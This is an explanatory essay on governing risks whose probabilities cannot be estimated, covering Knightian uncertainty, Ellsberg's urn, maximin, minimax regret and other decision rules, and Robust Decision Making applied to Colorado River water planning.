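# Governing risks whose probabilities cannot be estimated: robust strategies, staged commitments, scenarios and narratives

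## What it means that a probability cannot be estimated

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the study of how to choose a policy when nobody can defend a probability for the outcomes that matter most. When probabilities are available, the usual method is to multiply how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability, add up the results for each option, and compare the totals. A fire insurer can do this because it has records of many houses. A government deciding about sea defences for the end of the century, a new kind of banking crisis, or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) has no comparable record. It still has to make a decision, because doing nothing is also a decision.

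Engineers, economists and planners have developed several ways to manage risks without estimating their probabilities. Some test a strategy against thousands of simulated futures. Others decide in advance which measure will follow which warning sign, write a handful of scenarios, or reason from a causal account of the situation. All this work draws on an objection to probability that is about a century old, though a strong school of thought holds that the objection is confused.

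### Knight, Keynes and the single case

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight reasoned that if firms knew the probability of every outcome, they could spread their losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, and competition would eliminate profit. He concluded that the profits firms do make must come from a kind of ignorance that averaging cannot remove.

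Knight distinguished three grounds for stating a probability. A gambler can calculate one from the symmetry of a die before any throw, and an insurer can calculate one from records of past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can form an estimate from the figures he has, but he has no set of similar cases from which to work out how often such estimates are wrong. Knight called the first two cases "risk" and the third "uncertainty". Risk in this narrow sense means that the decision-maker knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Economists now use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean that the decision-maker can list the outcomes but cannot justify probabilities for them.

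Knight did not think the line was sharp. With a loose enough standard of similarity, any event can be put in a class, so one could ask what share of past factory extensions paid off. But he found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on that figure. One could produce a probability for an unprecedented catastrophe in the same way, and the same doubt applies, because the answer depends on which past events one counts as similar.

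Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that John Maynard Keynes made a related argument in the same year as Knight, independently of him. One of Keynes's examples was a lawsuit by a woman who had reached the last 50 of a competition with 12 prizes and about 6,000 entrants, then lost her chance through the organiser's breach of contract. The organiser argued that nobody could calculate what her chance had been worth because the final choice depended on his personal taste. The court held that a jury could still put a value on it. Keynes agreed that rough justice required a figure and that twelve-fiftieths of a prize was the obvious one, but he noticed that reaching this figure meant ignoring evidence. The woman had come first in her district, which made her chance better than that of finalists who had not, but nobody could say by how much.

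Keynes also held that some probabilities cannot even be ranked against each other. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and a walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. Sixteen years later, in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article answering critics of his book, Keynes (1937) described degrees of uncertainty. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain at all, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the social position of the wealthy in 1970, and that no probability could be calculated for them.

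Keynes and Knight both conceded that people act as if they knew the probabilities even when they don't. Keynes observed that because people have to act, they behave as if they had summed up the advantages of each course, weighted by probability. They do this by following conventions, such as treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, taking current prices to be a correct summary of prospects, and copying each other. He thought these conventions were flimsy and could collapse without warning. Knight conceded more. He wrote that when a person faces a single isolated case, the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct, because the person turns the opinion into odds and acts on them. He thought most decisions are not isolated, since errors partly cancel over a lifetime of judgments, but he made an exception for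 a decision that stakes one's whole fortune or one's life. That makes Knight an awkward authority for anyone who thinks an unprecedented catastrophe needs its own theory of choice, although he added that the size of the stake, as well as the odds, should influence the decision.

### Degrees of not knowing

Later writers found the split between risk and uncertainty too coarse. Walker and colleagues (2003) grade uncertainty by level. The level closest to certainty is *statistical uncertainty*, which statistics can describe adequately; this is Knight's risk. Under *scenario uncertainty*, analysts can state a range of outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to give any of them a probability. Under *recognised ignorance*, they know neither the relationships that drive the system nor its statistics, and have only a weak scientific basis even for writing scenarios. The level furthest from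 certainty is *total ignorance*, where people do not know that they do not know. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), which examines the scheme from a philosophical perspective, calls this level total uncertainty.

The scheme also records which part of an analysis is uncertain: what the model should include, which equations it should use, what values its constants take, or the data that go into it. An engineer may, for example, trust every measurement but doubt the equations. Planners speak of *deep uncertainty* when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes or the probabilities of its inputs. This covers more than Knight's example of a manufacturer, who knew what purpose a factory served.

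Outcomes that nobody has imagined are a separate problem from known outcomes whose probabilities cannot be estimated. Knight allowed for them in passing, when he mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly blame anyone's judgment for missing them, and the economists John Kay and Mervyn King include them in what they call *radical uncertainty*. An analyst can list "something else" as a possible outcome and give it a probability, but she cannot choose a policy on that basis without knowing what each policy would yield if it happened. The literature that Mogensen and Thorstad survey has not settled how much this matters, and some philosophers hold that the standard theory needs only trivial repairs to accommodate it. Rules for choosing among policies use only the outcomes already listed, so they cannot find the missing ones. Planners mostly respond with procedures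 intended to miss fewer possibilities: they run models over wide ranges and ask participants for new strategies and new futures.

### The Bayesian reply and Ellsberg's urn

The case against Knight and Keynes is that anyone who acts has already put a probability on the outcome, whether or not she admits it. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, argued in 1926 that one can measure a belief by the bets its holder would take, and Bruno de Finetti independently reached the same idea in Italy. Roughly, one could offer a regulator a choice between $100 if a certain accident happens within ten years and $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red, then vary the number of red balls until she does not care which offer she gets. If that happens at seven red balls, her probability for the accident is 7%, and she needed no accident statistics to reach it.

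Leonard Savage, an American statistician, turned this into a theorem in 1954. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven postulates chooses as if she assigned one probability to each event and a utility to each outcome, and maximized expected utility. The most important postulate is part of what he called the sure-thing principle. It says that if two bets pay the same amount when some event occurs, that amount should not affect the choice between them. On this view, a government that declares the probability of a catastrophe unknowable and then permits the technology has acted as if the probability were low, and declining to state the number only keeps others from checking it.

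Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategic analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for a case in which sensible people would refuse to go along. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion; in the version on Econport, an online resource for teaching economics, a correct bet pays $100 and a wrong one nothing. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Offered instead a bet on "red or yellow" or a bet on "black or yellow", many of the same people take "black or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices. Writing $P$ for probability, the first implies

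$P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$,

while the second implies $P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow})$. Take yellow off both sides and black has become more probable than red.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, granted that sufficiently orderly bets would reveal numerical probabilities even for events without statistics. But he argued that bets on such events are not that orderly, even when people make them carefully. Savage had defended his postulates as maxims that a reasonable person would want to obey after thinking about them, so a reasonable person who still declines after doing so is evidence against his view. Ellsberg described such people as deliberate and consistent. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates suggest, though they do not expect the worst.

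A Bayesian can still argue that the pattern is a mistake. If someone tells the bettor, before she chooses between the two-colour bets, that the ball is yellow, both bets win. If she is told that it is not yellow, the choice is between red and black, and she prefers red. So she will not prefer "black or yellow" whatever she learns, yet she prefers it in advance. Her defence is that the two bets differ in advance. "Black or yellow" wins with a known chance of two in three, whereas "red or yellow" wins with a chance somewhere between one in three and certainty, and she was willing to give something up for the known figure. The disagreement is about whether that is a reasonable thing to want, which the urn example cannot settle. The example does show that acting does not by itself commit a person to one probability.

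When evidence does not support a single probability, it may still support a set of them. Philosophers who work with *imprecise probabilities* describe a person's state of belief as the set of all probability functions that her evidence does not rule out. A common picture is a committee whose members each assign definite probabilities. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for black range from zero to two thirds. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level for such cases to Walker's ladder, between statistical and scenario uncertainty.

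John Broome, a philosopher who has written on climate policy, argues that even when the evidence does not fix the probabilities, one should settle on a best guess, maximise expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad find that much of the planning literature is driven by the worry that the best option under that guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence equally allows. How often that happens depends on the payoffs.

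### The rules, applied to one invented case

In this example, a government must choose how to treat a new technology that may prove harmless, moderately harmful or catastrophic. The invented figures below measure how good each result would be, with a ban set at zero.

| Option | Harmless | Moderately harmful | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free development | 100 | 20 | −400 | 400 |
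| Staged development | 80 | 50 | −80 | 80 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Write $u(a,s)$ for the payoff of option $a$ if the world is in state $s$, and $p(s)$ for the probability of that state. *Expected utility* says to choose the option with the largest

$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$,

that is, the average payoff weighted by probability. With probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, free development scores 90 + 1.8 − 4 = 87.8, staging 75.7 and the ban 0, so free development wins. The rule uses everything in the table, and it needs three numbers that the government may be unable to defend.

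*Maximin* does not use probabilities. Under this rule, one chooses the option with the largest $\min_s u(a,s)$, the one whose worst case is least bad. The worst cases here are −400, −80 and 0, so the choice is the ban. It would be the same if the harmless column contained a payoff of a million, or if everyone agreed that the probability of catastrophe was one in a billion. This is roughly why Sunstein warns against the rule where avoiding the worst case means giving up very large benefits.

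Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a compromise around 1951. Pick a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for one's optimism, and choose the option with the largest

$\alpha \max_s u(a,s) + (1-\alpha)\min_s u(a,s)$.

At $\alpha = 0$ this rule is maximin. In the example, it selects the ban for $\alpha$ below 0.5, staging for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and about 0.94, and free development only above that. The government cannot determine from the evidence which $\alpha$ to use. The rule also ignores outcomes between the best and worst cases, so staging's 50 in the middle column does not count in its favor.

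*Minimax regret*, which Savage put forward in 1951, compares options inside each state. The regret of an option is the gap between what it yields in a state and what the best option would have yielded there:

$r(a,s) = \max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s)$.

The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, $\max_s r(a,s)$. If the technology proves harmless, the ban forgoes 100 and staging only 20. If it proves catastrophic, free development is 400 worse than the ban and staging is 80 worse. The maximum regret is therefore 400 for free development, 100 for the ban and 80 for staging, so staging is the choice. Many people find this the most sensible of the answers, since the result of staging is never far from that of the option that would have been best in hindsight.

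A fourth option could be a crash programme of defences that yields −50 if the technology is harmless, −50 if it is moderately harmful and 40 if it is catastrophic. Nobody would choose it unless they thought catastrophe more than about 56% likely. But adding it raises the best attainable result in the catastrophic column from 0 to 40, which increases the regret of each original option in that column by 40. Staging has its largest regret in that column, so its maximum rises from 80 to 120. The ban has its largest regret in the harmless column, so its maximum stays at 100. The largest regrets of the four options are now 440, 120, 100 and 150, and the ban replaces staging as the minimax-regret choice.

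Critics object that the government has reversed its preference between staging and the ban because of a programme it will not adopt, even though it has learned nothing new about the technology or either option. The regret rule therefore violates what decision theorists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In practice, this means that whoever draws up the list of options can steer the result by adding a decoy. A defender can answer that regret was always about missed opportunities, and that the defence programme reveals one. That concern is coherent, but it makes the recommendation depend on whether the list is complete, and under deep uncertainty the list is one of the things people are least sure of. Expected utility, maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid this problem because each scores an option from its own row alone.

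*Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, applies the caution of maximin to the committee of probabilities. For a set $C$ of admissible probability functions, choose the option with the largest

$\min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$,

the best expected payoff on the least favourable odds in the set. It reproduces both of the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. In the invented case, suppose that the government puts moderate harm at 9% and can say only that catastrophe lies between 1% and 10%. At the gloomy end free development is worth 42.8 and staging 61.3, so staging wins. If the set shrinks to the single point of 1%, the rule turns into expected utility and picks free development; if the set includes every possible probability, it turns into maximin and picks the ban. The answer therefore rests on where the set stops, and Mogensen and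 Thorstad complain that the most extreme members of the committee end up deciding everything. A more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best on at least one member's odds, has the opposite defect. With a wide enough set it would allow all three policies here.

A planner who uses *satisficing* sets a standard $t$ and accepts any option with $u(a,s) \ge t$ in every state under consideration, rather than searching for the best option. If the government's standard is to lose no more than 100 in any state, staging and the ban both pass. If the government also requires a gain of at least 40 in every state without a catastrophe, only staging passes. Planners who look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, often take a similar approach. The result depends heavily on the standard, but the rule doesn't specify how to choose it.

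So different respectable decision rules support three policies, even though the table is small and fully specified. Agreeing that the probabilities are unknown is therefore not enough to choose a policy.

### Which side of the threshold

One can also turn the question round, and ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be before the choice changed. Drop the middle state to keep the algebra short, and let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe. The expected payoffs are

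- free development: $100(1-p) - 400p = 100 - 500p$
- staged development: $80(1-p) - 80p = 80 - 160p$
- ban: $0$

Free development and staging are equally good where $100 - 500p = 80 - 160p$, which gives $p = 20/340$, or about 5.9%. Staging and the ban are equally good where $80 - 160p = 0$, at 50%. Staging is best in between. Analysts call this a *break-even* or threshold analysis. A government that uses it needs to know only whether the probability is below 5.9%, above 50% or in between. It does not need to know whether the probability is 8% or 30%, because staging is best at both.

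Both the Bayesian and the sceptic can accept this. The Bayesian was right that a choice implies something about probability: a government that permits free development, with these payoffs, acts as if catastrophe were less likely than about one in seventeen. But the choice implies only this upper limit, which people may well agree on even if they could never agree on an exact probability. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in a study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, applied the same method to climate policy. They mapped which policy did best at different probabilities of high climate damages and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions. Carbon taxes combined with technology subsidies did better than taxes alone when both probabilities were moderate or large.

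The width of a range of probabilities does not show how likely the true probability is to fall within it. Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s that a decision-maker who knows nothing about the probabilities should weigh all possible assignments equally and pick the option that is best on the largest share of them. Here free development is best on about 6% of the range from 0 to 1, staging on 44% and the ban on 50%, so Starr's rule recommends the ban. But the rule treats a 90% chance of catastrophe as no less credible than a 9% chance, which is itself a probability judgment that few people would defend.

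Break-even analysis fails to decide the matter when the defensible range straddles a threshold. If the evidence allows anything from 1% to 10%, the government is on both sides of 5.9% at once and has to fall back on one of the other rules, or find out more. The thresholds are also only as firm as the payoffs. In general, the threshold between a bolder and a more cautious option is

$p^* = \dfrac{g}{g + l}$,

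where $g$ is what the bolder option gains if all goes well and $l$ is what the cautious one saves if it does not: here 20 and 320. Suppose that an unrestrained catastrophe would cost 4,000 instead of 400, with everything else as before. The threshold for abandoning free development then falls from 5.9% to about 0.5%, and two people who agree entirely about the odds may now disagree about the policy.

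## Robust decision making on the Colorado River

In 1922 the Colorado River Compact promised 15 million acre-feet of water a year to seven American states, half to the four upstream and half to the three downstream. A 1944 treaty promised another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep and typically supplies three households for a year.) The river carries less than the 16.5 million promised. According to *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the large dams, the natural flow averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024 and only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. These flows are for Lees Ferry, the measuring point in Arizona near the line between the upper and lower basins. The Bureau's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell upstream and Lake Mead downstream, have lost much of their water since 2000.

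Hydrologists expect the Colorado River to get drier, but they disagree about how much, how fast, and how to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Conventional water planning depends on such probabilities. The planner projects demand, uses the statistics of past flows to estimate future ones, and looks for the cheapest plan that delivers water with the required reliability. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, planners instead start with a strategy, run it through thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and then change it.

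### The Basin Study, step by step

In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau began the Colorado River Basin Study, which looked about fifty years ahead. They used RDM for the parts on vulnerability and adaptation. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (RAND, 2013), by David Groves and colleagues, describes that work.

An RDM study begins with goals and ways of measuring them. The participants had many goals, including ones for hydropower, ecosystems and recreation, but the search for weaknesses concentrated on two. The upper basin should send at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream, averaged over ten years, and Lake Mead's surface elevation should stay above 1,000 feet. The participants also listed possible responses to a shortage: saving water in cities and on farms, reusing wastewater, and desalinating seawater and groundwater.

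The analysts combined 1,959 streamflow sequences with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the sequences rearranged the measured record, some came from reconstructions of the climate before measurements began, and some came from climate models. The analysts did not have to estimate how likely any future was. The Bureau's planning model then simulated the rivers and 12 reservoirs month by month to 2060 in every future, at first with the management rules already in force.

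That produces a very large table of successes and failures, which is of little use by itself. *Scenario discovery* is the search for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, such as those with the highest average flow. Each time, it removes the slice that most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. Analysts have to decide when to stop, because further trimming raises that share but also discards more of the failures.

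The lower basin was vulnerable when both the long-term average flow at Lees Ferry fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. In the climate projections, all at least 2°F warmer than the past, these conditions corresponded to precipitation below 105% of the historical average. So the lower basin could run short even if slightly more rain and snow fell than before. The upper basin failed when flow declined steadily, a pattern that appeared only in projections of the future.

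Conditions like these are more useful to a water manager than the percentage of futures in which the system fails, because she can compare them with gauge readings. According to the study, the lower basin's conditions had already occurred in the historical record. The drought condition, at least, has occurred again since 2000. Flows averaged 12.4 million acre-feet over those 25 years, which is possible only if at least one eight-year stretch averaged below 13 million.

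The participants then assembled four portfolios of measures. One favoured reliable supply and another favoured the environment. A third contained every measure in either of these, and a fourth contained only the measures in both, which made it the easiest to agree on. Within each portfolio, they ranked the measures by how much water each would yield for its cost.

The analysts simulated each portfolio as a simple staged commitment rather than a fixed building programme. Each simulated year, a manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow of the previous five years, and started the next measure on the portfolio's list when these fell below set trigger values. In futures with declining supply, the inclusive and the reliability portfolios left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years. They cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio cost less,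 at $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion, but protected the lake less well.

In a 2015 follow-on study, Evan Bloom compared triggered versions of the inclusive portfolio with two fixed strategies, one that built nothing new and one that built everything. He measured regret as the extra water a strategy would still have needed to hold Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Building nothing did badly in dry futures, and building everything did badly in wet ones because much of the investment was unnecessary. The triggered strategies did tolerably in both, though some still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. More sensitive triggers reduced the number of failures but widened the range of possible costs. No setting was always best, so the choice depended on how much a planner would pay for reliability.

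Bloom also modelled how fast a planner would learn which future she was in. In one example, the planner begins in 2012 with a 50% belief in declining supply, 25% in severely declining supply and 25% in all other futures, and the river then follows the severe path. By 2040 she has ruled out the milder futures but is still not certain that the decline is severe. This learning is slow compared with the lead time of large water projects, so Bloom suggested that the basin find 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030, then review the evidence and raise this to more than 3.6 million in the following decade if the signs pointed to a severe decline.

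The original portfolios thus became a list of measures with rules for when to start each, and the basin went ahead with developing those with the least regret. But in many futures nothing on the list was enough. Bloom estimated that a planner who thought severe decline about 30% likely would need to go beyond the list, to water pricing, markets or new technology. That 30% is a break-even probability of the kind described earlier.

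### The rules after 2026

The rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead dated from 2007 and were due to expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation developed six alternatives to replace them and published a draft environmental impact statement in January 2026. *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft, explains that the agency avoided a conventional risk analysis because hydrologists could not agree on which set of streamflows to simulate. The percentage of simulations in which a reservoir falls too low depends heavily on which set is used.

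The Bureau instead ran each alternative through 1,200 futures, combining 400 streamflow sequences with three starting reservoir levels. It defined robustness as the percentage of futures in which an alternative meets a stated goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month to 2060. The turbines at Glen Canyon Dam, which holds the lake back, need a level of at least 3,490 feet. The draft contains more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability for 17 kinds of resource, from electricity to fish.

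Under the Bureau's Supply Driven alternative, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the worst ten-year drought averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The years 2012 to 2021 averaged 11.8 million, so the alternative can be expected to miss the goal unless the future is wetter than the recent past. This conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between the competing forecasts. SciTechDaily's *Lake Powell Just Hit Its Lowest Level Ever* reported that the lake stood at 3,517 feet on 10 September 2026, only 17 feet above that level, before any of the new rules had taken effect.

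The Bureau of Reclamation tried to involve the parties in the analysis. It ran six training webinars and opened a website where anyone could design and test an operating strategy. By November 2025 users had created 356 strategies, and their experiments influenced the design of one of the six alternatives. But the process ended without a consensus, according to the Bureau's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The Bureau published the final statement on 31 July 2026, and the Interior Department issued its decision on 21 August.

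The decision sets a broad ten-year framework, but the detailed guidelines cover only 2027 and 2028. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) presents this as flexibility to respond to continued drought and to any agreement the states may reach. The finding about the driest futures has hardly changed since the Basin Study. In the final statement, the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) warned that under critically dry conditions even large and unprecedented cuts "may not be enough to stabilize storage".

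The cuts fall entirely on the lower basin and total 3.5 million acre-feet over two years, according to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*. Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet a year, and Nevada loses 210,000 of its 300,000 acre-foot entitlement. Nevada sued three days after the decision, and Arizona joined in October. An environmental group sued separately in December over threatened fish in the Grand Canyon, according to La Nación's *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules*.

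Arizona, California and Nevada have meanwhile drafted an agreement to share the cuts more evenly from 1 January 2027. They sent the draft to the federal government in late November, but the agreement does not include California's Imperial Irrigation District, the largest single user of the river's water. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Los Angeles area's water agency would probably have to make most or all of California's contribution, and that its board had not yet approved a plan to do so.

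Much of the disagreement on the Colorado is about legal rights to water. The upper basin refused mandatory cuts because it claims senior rights, and Arizona claims that the upper basin owes it water. Advocates of RDM present it as a way for people who disagree about the future to agree on a decision anyway, but these disputes are about who should go without water. Simulation cannot settle that, though it can show roughly how much less water the basin must use in a dry decade.

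### A lake with an unknown threshold

Robert Lempert, one of RDM's main developers, and Myles Collins compared RDM's recommendations with those of another method on a simulated lake, which has not been done for the Colorado River. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007), they considered a community that benefits from activities that pollute its lake. Above some concentration, the pollution makes the lake eutrophic, meaning that algae take over, and the change may be irreversible. The community doesn't know where this threshold is or how the lake would respond beyond it.

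Lempert and Collins compared a strategy that maximises expected utility, a precautionary strategy and three approaches to robustness. The three approaches were giving up some of the best attainable performance to be less sensitive to mistaken assumptions, seeking acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. Similar strategies ranked as the most robust under all three. Lempert and Collins concluded that these strategies retain the spirit of precaution while avoiding some of its drawbacks, and that they may be preferable to the optimal strategy when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options rich enough.

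An invented example shows what giving up some performance means. Suppose that heavy pollution is worth 10 to the community, moderate pollution is worth 6, and losing the lake subtracts 100. On the best estimate, heavy pollution has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold and moderate pollution 0.1%. The expected results are $10 - 2 = 8$ and $6 - 0.1 = 5.9$, so heavy pollution is optimal. If the chances are five times as large, the results become $10 - 10 = 0$ and $6 - 0.5 = 5.5$. Moderate pollution therefore yields 2.1 less than heavy pollution if the best estimate is right, and 5.5 more if the chances are five times as large. A ban on pollution yields 0 in both cases.

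Both of Lempert and Collins's conditions matter. If the best estimate is trustworthy, the community gives up the 2.1 for no benefit. If the community can only choose between heavy pollution and a ban, it has no moderate policy to choose. Their result also comes from a simple model with a range of possibilities they chose themselves, so it shows how the methods behave but not how well they protect real lakes.

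### Info-gap theory

RAND lists info-gap theory, the work of the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, alongside RDM among the methods for deep uncertainty. Its user states a best estimate of the uncertain quantity and a result she must achieve, and then works out how wrong the estimate can be before an option misses that result. The robustness of an option $q$ is

$\hat{h}(q) = \max\{\,h : \min_{u \in U(h)} R(q,u) \ge r_c\,\}$.

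Here $U(h)$ contains every value $u$ within a distance $h$ of the best estimate, $R(q,u)$ is the result of option $q$ if the true value is $u$, and $r_c$ is the required result. For each option, the analyst widens the range around the best estimate until the worst result inside it falls short of $r_c$. The distance reached is the option's robustness, and the analyst chooses the option with the highest robustness. If the best estimate of a river's flow is 13, a plan that works at any flow above 12 has a robustness of 1. A plan that works at any flow above 11 has a robustness of 2, so the analyst would choose it instead.

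The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that info-gap searches only near an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, may be far from the truth. A third plan, for example, might fail only when the flow is between 12.4 and 12.6 and work at every other flow, however low. Because the nearest failure is only 0.4 from the estimate of 13, info-gap ranks this plan below the one that fails at every flow under 12. That ranking is hard to defend if the estimate deserves little trust. An analyst can repeat the exercise from several estimates, but that is close to testing a wide range of futures, as in RDM.

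Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used both methods to choose a path for greenhouse gas emissions, given that the climate may have a threshold at an unknown point and that people can learn about it over time. The recommendations were similar but not identical. The methods differed in the order of the analysis, in how they treated gains versus losses and in their use of imprecise probabilities. The similar results are mildly reassuring for a planner who has to pick one method. But a single problem cannot show that local search is harmless in general, and Lempert had helped to create one of the methods.

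Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is no evidence yet on whether these decisions turn out better in the long run, because the tools are recent and the policies play out over decades. The experiments so far have studied how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. The case for choosing robust strategies therefore has to rest largely on argument, and Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties for it.

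### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

A planner who prefers the strategy that succeeds in more futures needs some way of measuring "more". With $N$ simulated futures, the Bureau's measure of robustness for an alternative $a$ is

$\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v(a,s_i)$,

where $v(a,s_i)$ is 1 if the alternative meets the goal in future $s_i$ and 0 if it does not. But this is exactly the formula for expected utility when every future has the probability $1/N$ and the only thing of value is meeting the goal. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues had noticed the same equivalence in 1972, for a measure of robustness that counts how many acceptable plans a first decision leaves open.

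The Bureau uses its scores only to rank the alternatives, not to estimate probabilities, and it calculates them over a wider range of conditions than a risk analysis would use. The ranking can still depend on the mix of futures. For example, one set of rules might meet its goal in 90% of wet futures and 30% of dry ones, while another meets it in 70% and 60%. If half the futures are wet, the second set ranks higher, with 65% against 60%. If three-quarters are wet, the first ranks higher, with 75% against 67.5%. The two sets tie when 60% of the futures are wet.

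Analysts chose the mix of 400 streamflow sequences for the Colorado. Of these, 36 rearrange the record since 1988, 64 come from climate models and 100 follow a drying trend. An algorithm chose the other 200 from two larger collections so that they would differ as much as possible from those already included and from each other. The analysts had first removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences in the larger collection because they thought them implausibly wet. At least half of the final 400 contain a ten-year drought worse than any since 1906. This mix is a sensible way to look for failures because it fills the gaps between familiar cases, but it is less suitable for counting successes because a rare extreme counts as much as an ordinary decade.

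RDM can also compare strategies across a set of probability distributions instead of a set of futures. This does not avoid the problem if the planner weights the distributions by how likely each is to be right because, as Savage objected, the weights then combine them into a single distribution. For example, if she gives equal weight to two estimates of the probability of a severe drought, 1% and 9%, she is committed to a probability of 5%, even though she said that nobody could defend a single number.

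Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that weights are probabilities only if they cover a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers who represent belief by a set of probability functions hold that no member of the set is the correct one. On that view, one can say that a policy does well on most of the set without saying that anything is probable. But Mogensen and Thorstad doubt how widely this reply applies, because planners often describe probabilities as "unknown", as though there were correct ones to discover. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts futures, as the Bureau does, because exactly one future will happen.

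The objection largely succeeds against the rankings but applies much less to scenario discovery. Scenario discovery found that a set of rules fails when flow during a ten-year drought averages below 11.9 million acre-feet a year. That finding depends on the hydrological model and slightly on the sample, but planners can use it without counting wet and dry futures. A planner who also wants a ranking can compute it under several mixes of futures and report where the order changes.

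### Why settle for good enough?

It is also unclear why robustness should be paired with satisficing. Starr's rule, which counts the probability assignments under which an option is best, is a robustness criterion that optimises.

The usual defence of satisficing comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Searching takes effort, so a person who examines options one at a time does well to stop at the first that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that this may justify simplifying the analysis, but planners choosing among strategies already identified have finished searching. The philosopher Michael Slote went further than Simon, arguing that one may take a satisfactory option even when a better one would take no more money or effort. That would permit a planner to choose a strategy even if another performed better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this by treating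 robust satisfactoriness as a requirement for a good choice and letting other considerations then eliminate the inferior strategies.

Their positive argument is an analogy with voting, in which each admissible probability function is a voter and each policy is a candidate. Starr's rule then corresponds to plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting, in which each voter approves every candidate she finds acceptable and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

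Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. The mixture wins. Now suppose planners divide the mixture into two versions, one with a slightly larger subsidy, and its supporters split evenly between them. Under plurality voting, the tax now wins with 40% against 30% for each version, although nobody has changed their mind about taxes. Under approval voting, most people who accept one version also accept the other, so the tax gains nothing from the split. This matters for policies because planners can divide any policy into as many variants as they like.

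The protection against decoy options works only if the standard for approval is fixed. RDM analysts usually call a strategy satisfactory when its regret is small, so a decoy can change the verdict, as it did under the minimax-regret rule. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the problem of added options and recommend an absolute standard, which they argue also suits catastrophes better. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, regret would be zero despite the catastrophe.

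The Colorado planners had already mostly met this condition. They judged Lake Powell against a fixed level of 3,500 feet, and Bloom measured regret from a fixed level of Lake Mead instead of from the best rival strategy. But a pass-or-fail standard discards information. A future in which Lake Powell spends one month at 3,499 feet counts as a failure, just like one in which the dam cannot release water for years. Approval voting has the same limitation, because voters cannot show how strongly they object. Mogensen and Thorstad regard other voting methods as the biggest obstacle to their own argument, because approval voting may be better than plurality voting but worse than a method that needs no threshold of acceptability.

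## Staged commitments in the Thames Estuary flood plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has followed a staged commitment for London since 2012, whereas the Colorado analysts only simulated one. The agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan fixes in advance which measure it will take in response to each observed sign, but the dates of the measures can change if the sea rises faster or slower than expected.

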